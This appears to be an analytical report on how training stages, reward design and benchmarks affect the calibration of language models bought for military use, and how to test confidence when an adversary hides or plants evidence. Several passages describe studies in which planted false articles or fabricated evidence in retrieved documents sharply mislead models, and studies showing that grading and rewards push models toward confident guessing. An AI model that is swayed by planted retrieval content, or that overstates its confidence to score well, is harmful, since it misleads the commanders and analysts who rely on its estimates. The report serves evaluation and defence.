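An evaluator who finds a model overconfident will want to know when the problem arose, because developers can fix some causes in training, while users have to work around others. Commercial models are first pretrained to predict the next token. Developers then train them further with example answers, preference training, and rewards for solving problems that a program can check. A defense contractor may train the model again on military text. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated token probabilities, and the later rounds often distort them.

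### Why next-word training rewards calibration

During pretraining, the penalty for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with "intact" in a fraction $q$ of cases, and the model gives that word a probability of $p$. The average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. The logarithmic penalty is therefore proper, like the Brier score, and the model does best by matching the frequencies in the text.

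*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) extends this reasoning from single words to groups of possible texts. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on a group that makes up only 70% of the training text. Scaling down the group's probability would reduce the average penalty, at an initial rate equal to the gap of 0.20. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should not finish training with such a gap. The argument compares only one group of likely texts with the rest, so it supports a weaker claim about calibration than a low ECE would.

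*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even small pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered questions directly, but poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems.

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still state its confidence inaccurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had only been pretrained, to state its confidence in answers about short passages. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.53. A calibrated model can also still invent facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model would have the same difficulty naming the commander of an obscure regiment if only one press release had mentioned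 him or her.

### How preference training sharpens probabilities

Preference training usually tries to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. A number called $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is held there. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the probabilities that strike the best balance:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

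Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability of writing answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a model that gives 60% to "the brigade will withdraw" and 40% to "the brigade will stay". If the reward for the first answer is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times e^{1/0.5}=1.5\times 7.39\approx 11.1$$

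so the model now gives "withdraw" about 92%. With a $\beta$ of 2, which holds the model more tightly, the result would be 71%. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would be above 99.99%.

The calculation has the same form as an update on evidence. Multiplying the odds by 7.39 would be correct after a report from a source that is right 88% of the time, but here there is no report. The reward might carry some information about the truth, for instance if the raters know the subject. Even then, the new probability would be correct only if $\beta$ matched the strength of that information.

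Reward models make it possible to compare the result of preference training with what raters wanted. In the standard method for training them, a reward gap of 1 between two answers means that about 73% of raters prefer the first. A language model that initially chose each answer half the time, trained on that reward gap with a $\beta$ of 0.5, would end up choosing the first 88% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this exaggeration of raters' preferences preference collapse. They found that it spreads to multiple-choice questions, where models put too much probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

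Some of this damage is reversible. If training multiplied the odds by 7.39 on every question, an evaluator could divide the model's odds by 7.39 and recover the original probabilities. If the factor varies from question to question, no single correction will work, and the model may also have lost some of its ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may not reach, and it does not determine how a model will behave on questions unlike those in its training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula applies when a program rewards correct answers, as well as when the reward comes from human preferences.

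### When the reward favors confident wording

Training can also make a model sound more certain because raters, or the reward models that imitate them, give higher scores to confident language. This would affect stated and implied confidence even if $\beta$ were set perfectly.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical answers, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a random score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the original dataset marked that answer as worse. The paper also compared two language models with their preference-trained versions on common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence scores were spread out before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterward.

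A defense buyer could ask a vendor to repeat this test with intelligence estimates. The vendor would take 100 estimates, write each one once with "likely" and once with "almost certain", and record which version the reward model scores higher. If the "almost certain" versions consistently scored much higher, the reward would be pushing the model toward stronger terms regardless of the evidence.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) for the finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Staff could therefore paste a model's draft into a new session, present it as a colleague's work, and ask how likely its claims are. They would need to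 check that the new estimates are better calibrated and not just lower.

### Why common benchmarks encourage guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, blame part of the problem on how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points if it guesses and 0 if it answers "I don't know", so always guessing maximizes its expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

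They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect

$$0.8\times 1-0.2\times 9=-1$$

from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. At 95%, it can expect 0.5 points and should answer.

The arithmetic proves that this kind of grading rewards guessing, but not how much of current models' overconfidence the grading caused. A model could guess often and remain calibrated if it labeled its guesses as guesses, but most benchmarks don't reward this. This matters to the Pentagon, which relies on benchmarks that vendors provide, according to War on the Rocks. A buyer who picks the model with the highest score on such tests may be picking the one that guesses most often.

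### What before-and-after measurements show

In the best-known comparison, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably less so after post-training. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and few developers have published anything similar since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe the check as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

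Researchers have therefore run the comparison on smaller open models, which they can train themselves or obtain at each stage. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that Mistral-7B was better calibrated after pretraining, and after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, than after it had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning may have done less harm because it uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining.

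*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034, and reinforcement learning gave 0.135. But Qwen3 had already gone through reinforcement learning, and further reinforcement learning slightly reduced its calibration error because accuracy rose. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

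Supervised fine-tuning does not always help, either. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) measured how well a model's confidence before reasoning predicted which mathematics problems it would solve. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, for which 0.5 is chance. The original Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.594 on four sets of problems, and a copy fine-tuned on another model's worked solutions averaged 0.526. The researchers fine-tuned the copy only on solutions that reached the right answer, but they did not test whether the lack of failed examples caused the decline.

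Training that rewards checkable answers can inflate a model's confidence even when no human raters are involved. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident during such training and that their overconfidence on mathematics got worse. The models were already poorly calibrated before it, and every one evaluated had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3.

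Calibration differs widely between recent commercial models from different developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% on the paper's clean test set. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, so a calibrated model would have got about 2 wrong, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 wrong. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that set and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

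Overconfident models may still rank their answers usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. After the researchers removed 13 in an audit, its estimates for the other 87 had an AUROC of 0.714. A planner with estimates like these could work on the most promising problems first, but would need to check the estimates before relying on them as probabilities.

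These tests of finished products cannot attribute GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence to preference training. Only its developer has the earlier versions needed for a comparison.

### Rewards that make honest probabilities optimal

Developers can reward calibration directly. Damani and colleagues had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, then added the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

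$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p-\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. The rest is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Other penalties that look reasonable can fail. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalizing the absolute gap between confidence and correctness. This penalty rewards exaggeration, just as the scoring of the Middle East forecasts did. The table gives the expected reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct.

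| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Minus absolute gap | Minus squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the squared gap makes 60% the best figure to state.

The logarithmic penalty is a proper score, but it has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues analyzed it as a replacement for the Brier penalty and found that it no longer guaranteed an incentive to answer correctly. For the same 60% answer, reporting 60% confidence would earn an average reward of $0.60-0.67=-0.07$. A deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so the model would get a higher reward for the wrong answer.

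Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about short passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed, as an analyst might. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE |
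|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with only the correctness reward seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence every time, because its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50. On similar questions, its ECE fell below the pretrained model's because it was right more often, not because it had learned to state lower confidence when it was likely to be wrong. On other datasets, where its accuracy hardly improved, its calibration got worse.

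The Brier reward nearly eliminated the error on similar questions with little loss of accuracy, but a gap of 21 points remained on other datasets. A defense agency that buys a model trained this way on trivia and mathematics should expect its calibration error on military questions to be closer to the last column than to the 0.03. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) also found that Brier-based rewards left small models well calibrated, while correctness rewards left them overconfident. Neither experiment shows that the method works as well on the much larger models that the Pentagon buys.

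Leng and colleagues' remedy does not need correct answers. They retrained the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and to low confidence on answers they had rejected. This reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 points compared with ordinary preference training and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on one set of school mathematics problems. Their alternative method adjusts the reward according to whether an answer scores above or below a running average. The adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so in theory the model earns the most by always stating 0% or 100%. The method lowered calibration error in their experiments, but unlike a proper score, it does not guarantee that stating true confidence earns the highest expected reward.

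A buyer who receives only the finished model can still fine-tune it if the developer allows. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions from the subject of interest, such as medicine, and reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%. When they kept fine-tuning for higher accuracy, calibration error became harder to avoid, and they had to add a second term to the training objective. This term groups answers by confidence, measures the share of correct answers in each group, and moves the model's confidence toward that share. If 200 answers had confidence near 85% and 130 were correct, the target would be 65%.

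The results cover multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single letter. They are a good reason for an agency to assemble its own questions with known answers, but a model that is calibrated on multiple-choice questions could still write overconfident courses of action.

### What fine-tuning on military text might change

Defense developers fine-tune models to know military terms and procedures and to run without an outside connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b trained on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The developers claim that it matches or exceeds GPT-5 on four military test sets they created, except in two combinations of test and reasoning setting. These results measure task performance, and a model can match GPT-5's accuracy while being far more confident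 when it is wrong.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) presents a framework built around 336 doctrine publications. It reports that the framework is better calibrated than strong general-purpose models on 127 "historical counterfactuals" from 1945 to 2020, with horizons of one to five years. That evidence needs careful checking before anyone relies on it. Accounts of the period are likely to be in the models' training data, so good forecasts may reflect memory. And if the questions concern events that did not happen, as "counterfactual" normally implies, the score measures agreement with someone's judgment of what would have happened.

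One way fine-tuning on military text could harm calibration is by leading the model to memorize answers. Suppose the training set contains ten similar questions about river crossings, and the right answer is "yes" in seven. A model that cannot tell the questions apart minimizes its penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 70%. But if it sees them repeatedly, it can memorize the answers and reduce the penalty further by giving each correct answer a probability of nearly 100%. It may then be just as certain about an eleventh crossing. This is more likely with a small dataset. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, found miscalibration with every learning method they tried when data were scarce, although their experiments did not use military data. EdgeRunner's dataset has 1.6 million records, but the number of independent cases may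 be much smaller if many records repeat the same doctrine.

The style of doctrine may also make a fine-tuned model sound overconfident. Doctrine tells units what to do but seldom reports how often it worked. A model trained on it will probably write more unqualified assertions, which readers will take as confidence. Its token probabilities may rise too, because standard phrases are easy to predict whether or not they fit the situation. To check for this effect, an evaluator can put estimates from before and after fine-tuning in the same layout and have readers score how confident each one sounds.

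Military users also want fewer refusals, since general-purpose models may decline questions about weapons or attacks. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem. Removing refusals can change a calibration score even if the model's judgment stays the same. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and get 64 right. After fine-tuning, it answers all 100 with the same confidence and gets 10 of the 20 extra questions right. Its accuracy is now 74%, so it appears 6 points overconfident, although nothing changed on the original 80. Evaluators should therefore compare the two versions on the questions both answered and report the newly answered ones separately.

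A more serious risk is that training a model to stop refusing also trains it to stop admitting ignorance. The evaluator can test this by asking for the strength of an invented regiment or the location of a unit that the supplied reports never mention. If the original model answers "I don't know" and the fine-tuned one gives a figure or coordinates, the fine-tuning has removed admissions of ignorance that commanders need.

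Xiao and colleagues showed, using questions with known answers, that fine-tuning can also improve calibration. Their result is no reason to assume that training on manuals will have the same effect. Buyers of a military model, such as EdgeRunner's, Scale AI's Defense Llama or the US Army's TRACLM, should ask for calibration results from before and after its fine-tuning, on the same questions.

### Comparing versions on the same questions

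An update to a commercial model deserves the same scrutiny as a round of fine-tuning, because accuracy and calibration do not always improve together. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus:

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |

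Version 4.5 was 7 points more accurate than 4.1 but no better calibrated. Version 4.6 was barely more accurate than 4.5, but its calibration error was half as large. An officer who had learned to discount version 4.5's stated confidence would have discounted version 4.6's too much.

To compare two versions, the evaluator gives both the same questions, background reports and instructions. For question $i$, with outcome $o_i$, the change in squared error is

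$$d_i=(p_i^{\text{new}}-o_i)^2-(p_i^{\text{old}}-o_i)^2$$

A positive average change means that the new version is worse. The standard error of the average is $s_d/\sqrt n$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $n$ is the number of independent questions. If 200 questions produce an average change of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.011, so the deterioration is almost two standard errors from zero and deserves a closer look. If the evaluator had instead given each version its own 200 questions, and squared errors had a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error would have been 0.025 and the same deterioration would have been less than one standard error from zero. Matching the precision of the paired test would then take more than five times as many questions for each version.

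A change in the Brier score can come from either calibration or discrimination, so the evaluator should also compare each version's average confidence with its accuracy. If a developer or contractor supplies the intermediate versions, the evaluator can run the questions on each one to find which training stage caused a change.

Both versions should answer questions that resolve after both training cutoffs, because the newer version may have been trained on the outcomes of older questions. The evaluator therefore has to keep writing new questions and run the old version on them before the vendor withdraws it.

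### Testing within 30 days

War on the Rocks reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, reinforced the Pentagon's 30-day adoption rule by calling for new models to be deployed within a month. The tests take only a few days to run, but a new question with a deadline more than 30 days away will not resolve before the model is due to be deployed.

An evaluator can compare the overconfidence of the old and new versions on the day of release, before any outcomes are known. When both versions favor the same answers, they are equally accurate, so any difference in their average confidence is also a difference in their overconfidence. Suppose the old version has been 6 points overconfident on questions of a certain kind. If the new version gives the same answers to new questions of that kind with 7 points more confidence, it is probably about 13 points overconfident on them. The evaluator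 still needs the outcomes to tell whether the extra confidence went to the right answers. The comparison also leaves out questions on which the versions disagree, which may be the hardest ones.

A workable schedule might look like this:

| Days after release | Work | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Give both versions 200 open questions, the paired source prompts and the invented units | Shifts in confidence, wording and willingness to admit ignorance |
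| 4–14 | Score the questions with deadlines of up to ten days | Large changes in short-term calibration |
| 15–30 | Score the questions with deadlines of up to four weeks | Moderate changes, if the questions are independent |
| After 30 | Keep scoring the longer questions | Changes at the horizons that campaign planners use |

The schedule works only if the questions are ready before the model is, and it has to run often. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight on May 1. If each released a new model every three months, evaluators would face 32 releases a year, or one about every 11 days, so several evaluations would always be running at once. The June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars, but it did not assign the work to an office or direct money toward it. The office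 of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which might have taken on the work, lost about half its staff in May 2025.

With so few evaluators, it makes sense to spend the first days on uses where overconfidence could do the most damage. An office could meet the deadline by using the new model for travel forms and summaries, while keeping the old version for intelligence estimates and courses of action until enough questions have resolved to check the new model's calibration. The contract would then have to guarantee access to the old version for several months after the new one arrives.

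## Testing confidence when an adversary hides and deceives

A model can pass every calibration test on ordinary questions and still be badly overconfident when an enemy controls part of the evidence. Denial means withholding evidence, for example by moving a brigade at night under radio silence. Deception means planting false evidence, for example by letting the other side find a fake withdrawal order. If one kind of report precedes an attack two times in three, a model that answers 67% whenever it sees one is calibrated. An enemy who hides or plants such reports changes how often an attack follows them, so the same answer becomes wrong. Forecasting tournaments rarely test for this because few people would falsify evidence, such as economic statistics, to mislead the contestants.

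Some military researchers expect generative AI to make forgery easier. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes a 2023 article by researchers at China's Academy of Military Science. They warned that technological competitors could use generative AI to fake technical documents and mislead Chinese analysts. Recorded Future also sees a risk that Chinese counterintelligence could do the same to Western analysts, but it does not report a known case.

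### How far a planted report should move an estimate

Suppose the chance of an attack this week is 20%. A report of attack preparations appears 80% of the time if an attack is coming and 10% of the time if it is not. When the report arrives, the probability should rise to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.1}=\frac{0.16}{0.24}\approx 67\%$$

Now suppose the enemy wants to tie down the defender's reserves by making false attacks look real. In half of the quiet weeks when the report would not otherwise appear, the enemy plants it. The report then appears in 55% of quiet weeks (the original 10% plus half of the other 90%), and the probability should reach only

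$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.55}=\frac{0.16}{0.60}\approx 27\%$$

Over 1,000 such weeks, the honest source produces 240 reports, of which 160 are true. Deception raises the total to 600 reports, but still only 160 are true. A model that still answers 67% is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Even if the enemy planted the report in only a tenth of those quiet weeks, the right answer would fall to 51%.

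Several planted reports can mislead a model more than one. Each genuine, independent report multiplies the odds of an attack by 8, so a model that takes three planted reports at face value raises the odds from 0.25 to $0.25\times 8^3=128$, a probability above 99%. Suppose the enemy plants all three reports in half of the quiet weeks. Three reports then appear in about 50% of quiet weeks and in $0.8^3$, or 51%, of weeks with an attack, so they are almost worthless as evidence. The probability should stay at about 20%, lower than after a single report. German intelligence had this problem in 1944, when agents under British control sent consistent reports pointing to a landing at the Pas-de-Calais.

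Language models seem prone to treating repeated text as corroboration. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and events. Most of the models favored a government agency's version over a social media user's. When the researchers showed the same user's table twice, all 13 favored the user's version. But the models still preferred the government's version when two users' names appeared above a single copy of the table. The models responded more to the repeated text than to the number of sources, which is the opposite of what an analyst needs. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

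Schuster and colleagues measured answer-token probabilities without letting the models reason first, so current commercial models may behave differently. Evaluators can test this with the paired prompt described earlier, which adds a copied report.

### When silence means little

If no report arrives and the enemy cannot hide anything, the probability of an attack should fall from 20% to about 5%:

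$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.9}=\frac{0.04}{0.76}\approx 5\%$$

An enemy who can suppress three out of four genuine reports cuts the chance of a report before an attack from 80% to 20%. Silence is then almost as common before an attack as in a quiet week, so it should lower the probability of an attack only to 18%. If a model still gives 5%, attacks will occur more than three times as often as it forecast.

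Denial also makes the reports that get through weaker evidence, because the enemy has removed true reports while false alarms continue. A report that would have raised the probability to 67% should now raise it only to 33%.

A model also needs to distinguish a search that found nothing from no search at all. An evaluator can state in one prompt that a satellite passed over the assembly area in clear weather and detected no vehicles, and in another that cloud hid the area. Only the first report is evidence against an attack. If the model lowers its probability of an attack equally in both cases, it is treating a failure to observe the area as evidence that no vehicles were there.

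### A chess game with a hidden king

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested models' confidence about something an opponent hides. The models played a version of chess in which each player, starting on the fourth turn, can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. Capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was royal, and the software logged which piece actually was.

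The study's best-known figure is that a model was right in only 1 of 62 high-confidence cases. These were captures, not moves in general. Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving it at least a 50% chance of being royal, so a calibrated model would have been right about 31 times or more. It was right in none of the 22 cases in the first batch of games and 1 of the 40 in the second. Other models did better:

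| Model | High-confidence captures | Correct | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 | 0.3–9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, shorter output limit | 24 | 7 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer output limit | 10 | 4 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 | 22–79% |

The extreme result therefore comes from one small model, which ConfidenceBench had already found to be the worst calibrated of 15. Joshi replies that general miscalibration cannot explain the result, because about 99% of the model's excess Brier score came from the high-confidence captures. This argument is weak because squaring the errors makes confident misses dominate the score of any overconfident model. At the other end of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro's record is compatible with good calibration, but eight captures are too few to show that it is well calibrated.

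The selection of cases also makes the models look worse, because pieces that a player can capture are less likely to be royal than pieces in general. A careful player would allow for this, just as a planner should wonder why a supposed headquarters is so easy to reach.

No method that Joshi tried for locating the royal piece, including a purpose-built program with access to the game's internal state, consistently beat giving every piece the same probability. The model was confident when it should have spread its probabilities widely, which is also the mistake to look for when an enemy practices denial. The study does not test deception, since the opponent was a simple program that hid its royal piece without trying to mislead the model. It also does not establish that its results carry over to any other task.

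In one game, the model gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal and gave a third no chance. It captured the third for ordinary tactical reasons and won, because that piece was the royal one. An evaluation that scored only wins would have counted this as a success. Short tests were also misleading, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable move and set of probabilities 89% of the time in isolated positions but only 61% of the time during real games. Evaluators should therefore record probabilities throughout a long military exercise instead of relying on single questions.

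### What false documents do to confidence

Giving a model documents can worsen its calibration even when nobody is trying to deceive it. *Look It Up* (2025) found that commercial models were reasonably well calibrated without web search, and that adding it made them more accurate but systematically overconfident.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, looked at which documents cause the problem. They gave small open models a passage containing the right answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. In the two models they examined most closely, calibration error rose considerably while average stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding two irrelevant passages increased confidence. An officer who pastes more documents into a prompt may therefore get a more confident answer without supplying any more evidence.

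*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) is the clearest experiment on planted evidence. It used four invented worlds with 15,476 articles and excluded questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. Six models answered 587 questions, ten times each, under two conditions that differed only in whether a false article appeared at the top of the first search results. With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, while the models' stated confidence remained high.

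The models could have found the truth, because several other articles supported it. But GPT-5 barely searched more with the false article present, averaging 6.6 searches and article views per question instead of 6.5. In a small sample from one of the worlds, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The experiment placed the false article only in the top position, so it cannot separate the effect of the article's content from that of its rank. The tested models are also old now. Evaluators can repeat the experiment with current models and move the false article down the list.

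*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder kind of deception, in which fabricated evidence made false claims look well supported. Seven models rated their belief in 4,800 such claims from 1 to 5. The evidence raised the ratings by 93% on average, and GPT-5's rating of the most difficult claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. In a separate test of 800 requests for advice, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations.

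Some increase in confidence was reasonable, because human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. A reader who sees credible evidence and has no reason to suspect a forgery should become more confident. These ratings are not probabilities, so they cannot show how much of the increase was excessive.

### Matched cases with known answers

An evaluator can measure the excess by inventing cases in which the right probability is known. Each case has several versions that differ only in the evidence and in what the enemy can do. The model reads a background file that gives the rates from the example above, then states the probability of an attack.

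| Version | Evidence | What the enemy can do | Right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | One report of preparations | Nothing | 67% |
| Missing | A search found nothing | Nothing | 5% |
| Missing, with denial | A search found nothing | Suppress three in four genuine reports | 18% |
| Conflicting | One report, but a second, equally good source found nothing | Nothing | 31% |
| Possibly planted | One report of preparations | Plant it in half of the quiet weeks without one | 27% |

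The evaluator randomly draws the attacks and reports by computer at the stated rates, so every case has an outcome. For each version, the results should give the average probability, the share of cases with an attack, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, and the Brier score. The rates should vary between scenarios, or a model could learn to answer 27% whenever a prompt mentions deception.

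Evaluators have to score planted and unplanted reports together, because the model cannot tell them apart. No attack follows a planted report, so a model that correctly answers 27% would look overconfident by 27 points if it were scored on those alone. An attack follows 67% of the unplanted reports, and the rest are ordinary false alarms, so on those the same answer would look 40 points too low. Scoring the two kinds separately is useful only when the text contains clues to the forgery, because a model that notices the clues should give lower probabilities for the planted reports.

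The evaluator compares the "honest" and "possibly planted" versions to check whether confidence falls when deception becomes plausible. Both versions should contain the same report, word for word, including its source grade. The probability should drop by 40 points from the first to the second. If it drops by 5, the model has largely ignored the enemy's opportunity to deceive. A third version should say that the enemy often plants reports but cannot reach this source. The probability should then stay at 67%, and a drop would suggest that the model is reacting to the word "plants" instead of to the enemy's access.

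These cases partly test arithmetic, because they state how often the enemy plants reports and real intelligence files don't. A second set should describe the enemy's access and habits in ordinary prose. The evaluator then won't know the right probability for any single case, but will still know whether it should rise or fall between versions, and can score the forecasts against the outcomes.

Test designers can build realistic cases from historical deceptions, changing names and places so that the model doesn't recognize the events. But well-known cases such as Normandy are a biased sample, because people tend to remember the deceptions that worked. If every case in the test contains a deception, a model can score perfectly by disbelieving everything. Each deception therefore needs a matching case from a similar campaign in which the suspicious report was true.

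### When a suspicious model dismisses a true warning

Teaching a model to suspect deception can make it reject good intelligence. Wan and colleagues tried to protect models by having another model analyze the intent behind the evidence and add a warning. This reduced average belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. But all 4,800 claims were false, so a warning to distrust everything would also have looked effective.

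They also tested whether GPT-5 could detect the deceptive intent, and it recognized about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting the false claim it was written for. Genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this result does not show that a model can tell genuine evidence from fabricated evidence. The experiment needs an equal number of true claims with genuine evidence. A useful warning would lower belief in the false claims much more than in the true ones.

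Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that carries a different risk. They train models to fall back on what they learned in training when documents contradict one another, because the models cannot determine which document is right. That may work for trivia, but training data cannot include where an enemy brigade is this morning. A model that followed this rule could disregard a true warning because of a single false denial.

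Current models already discount hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for probabilities in everyday scenarios before and after adding a new sentence that began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second wording moved the probability 2 to 9 points less in the expected direction.

Jhang does not claim to know how far the models should move. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but hearsay made several models more likely to move in the wrong direction. In the attack example, a report of preparations should lower the probability of an attack only if the enemy plants such a report in more than 78% of the quiet weeks that would otherwise have none.

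The Brier scores of three imaginary models show the danger of testing only under deception. The scores are calculated for the weeks when a report arrives, and lower is better.

| Model | Enemy cannot plant reports | Enemy plants reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every report and answers 67% | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Distrusts every report and answers 5% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Answers 67% or 27%, depending on the enemy's access | 0.22 | 0.20 |

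Under deception, the model that dismisses everything performs better than the one that believes everything. When the source is honest, the dismissive model is by far the worst of the three and would ignore every true warning.

The evaluator should therefore report how many true warnings a model dismisses as well as how many planted ones it accepts. In the example, 17% is a natural cutoff for dismissal. As long as the enemy cannot suppress genuine reports, the probability of an attack should fall no lower than that, even if the enemy planted the report in every quiet week that would otherwise have none.

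The evaluator can add an instruction such as "consider whether the enemy planted this report" and count again. If the model now accepts fewer planted reports and dismisses about as many true ones as before, the instruction has helped it tell them apart. But if the average probability drops from 67% to 40% for both kinds of report, the model has become more cautious without getting better at recognizing deception.

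Models may be especially likely to dismiss a true warning just after they have learned of a deception. An evaluator can test this by telling the model that the last three reports from one source were forged, then giving it a new report from a different source that the enemy cannot reach. The right answer is still 67%, and a much lower one means that the model is wrongly discounting the second source because of the forgeries.

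## Testing warnings of rare military events

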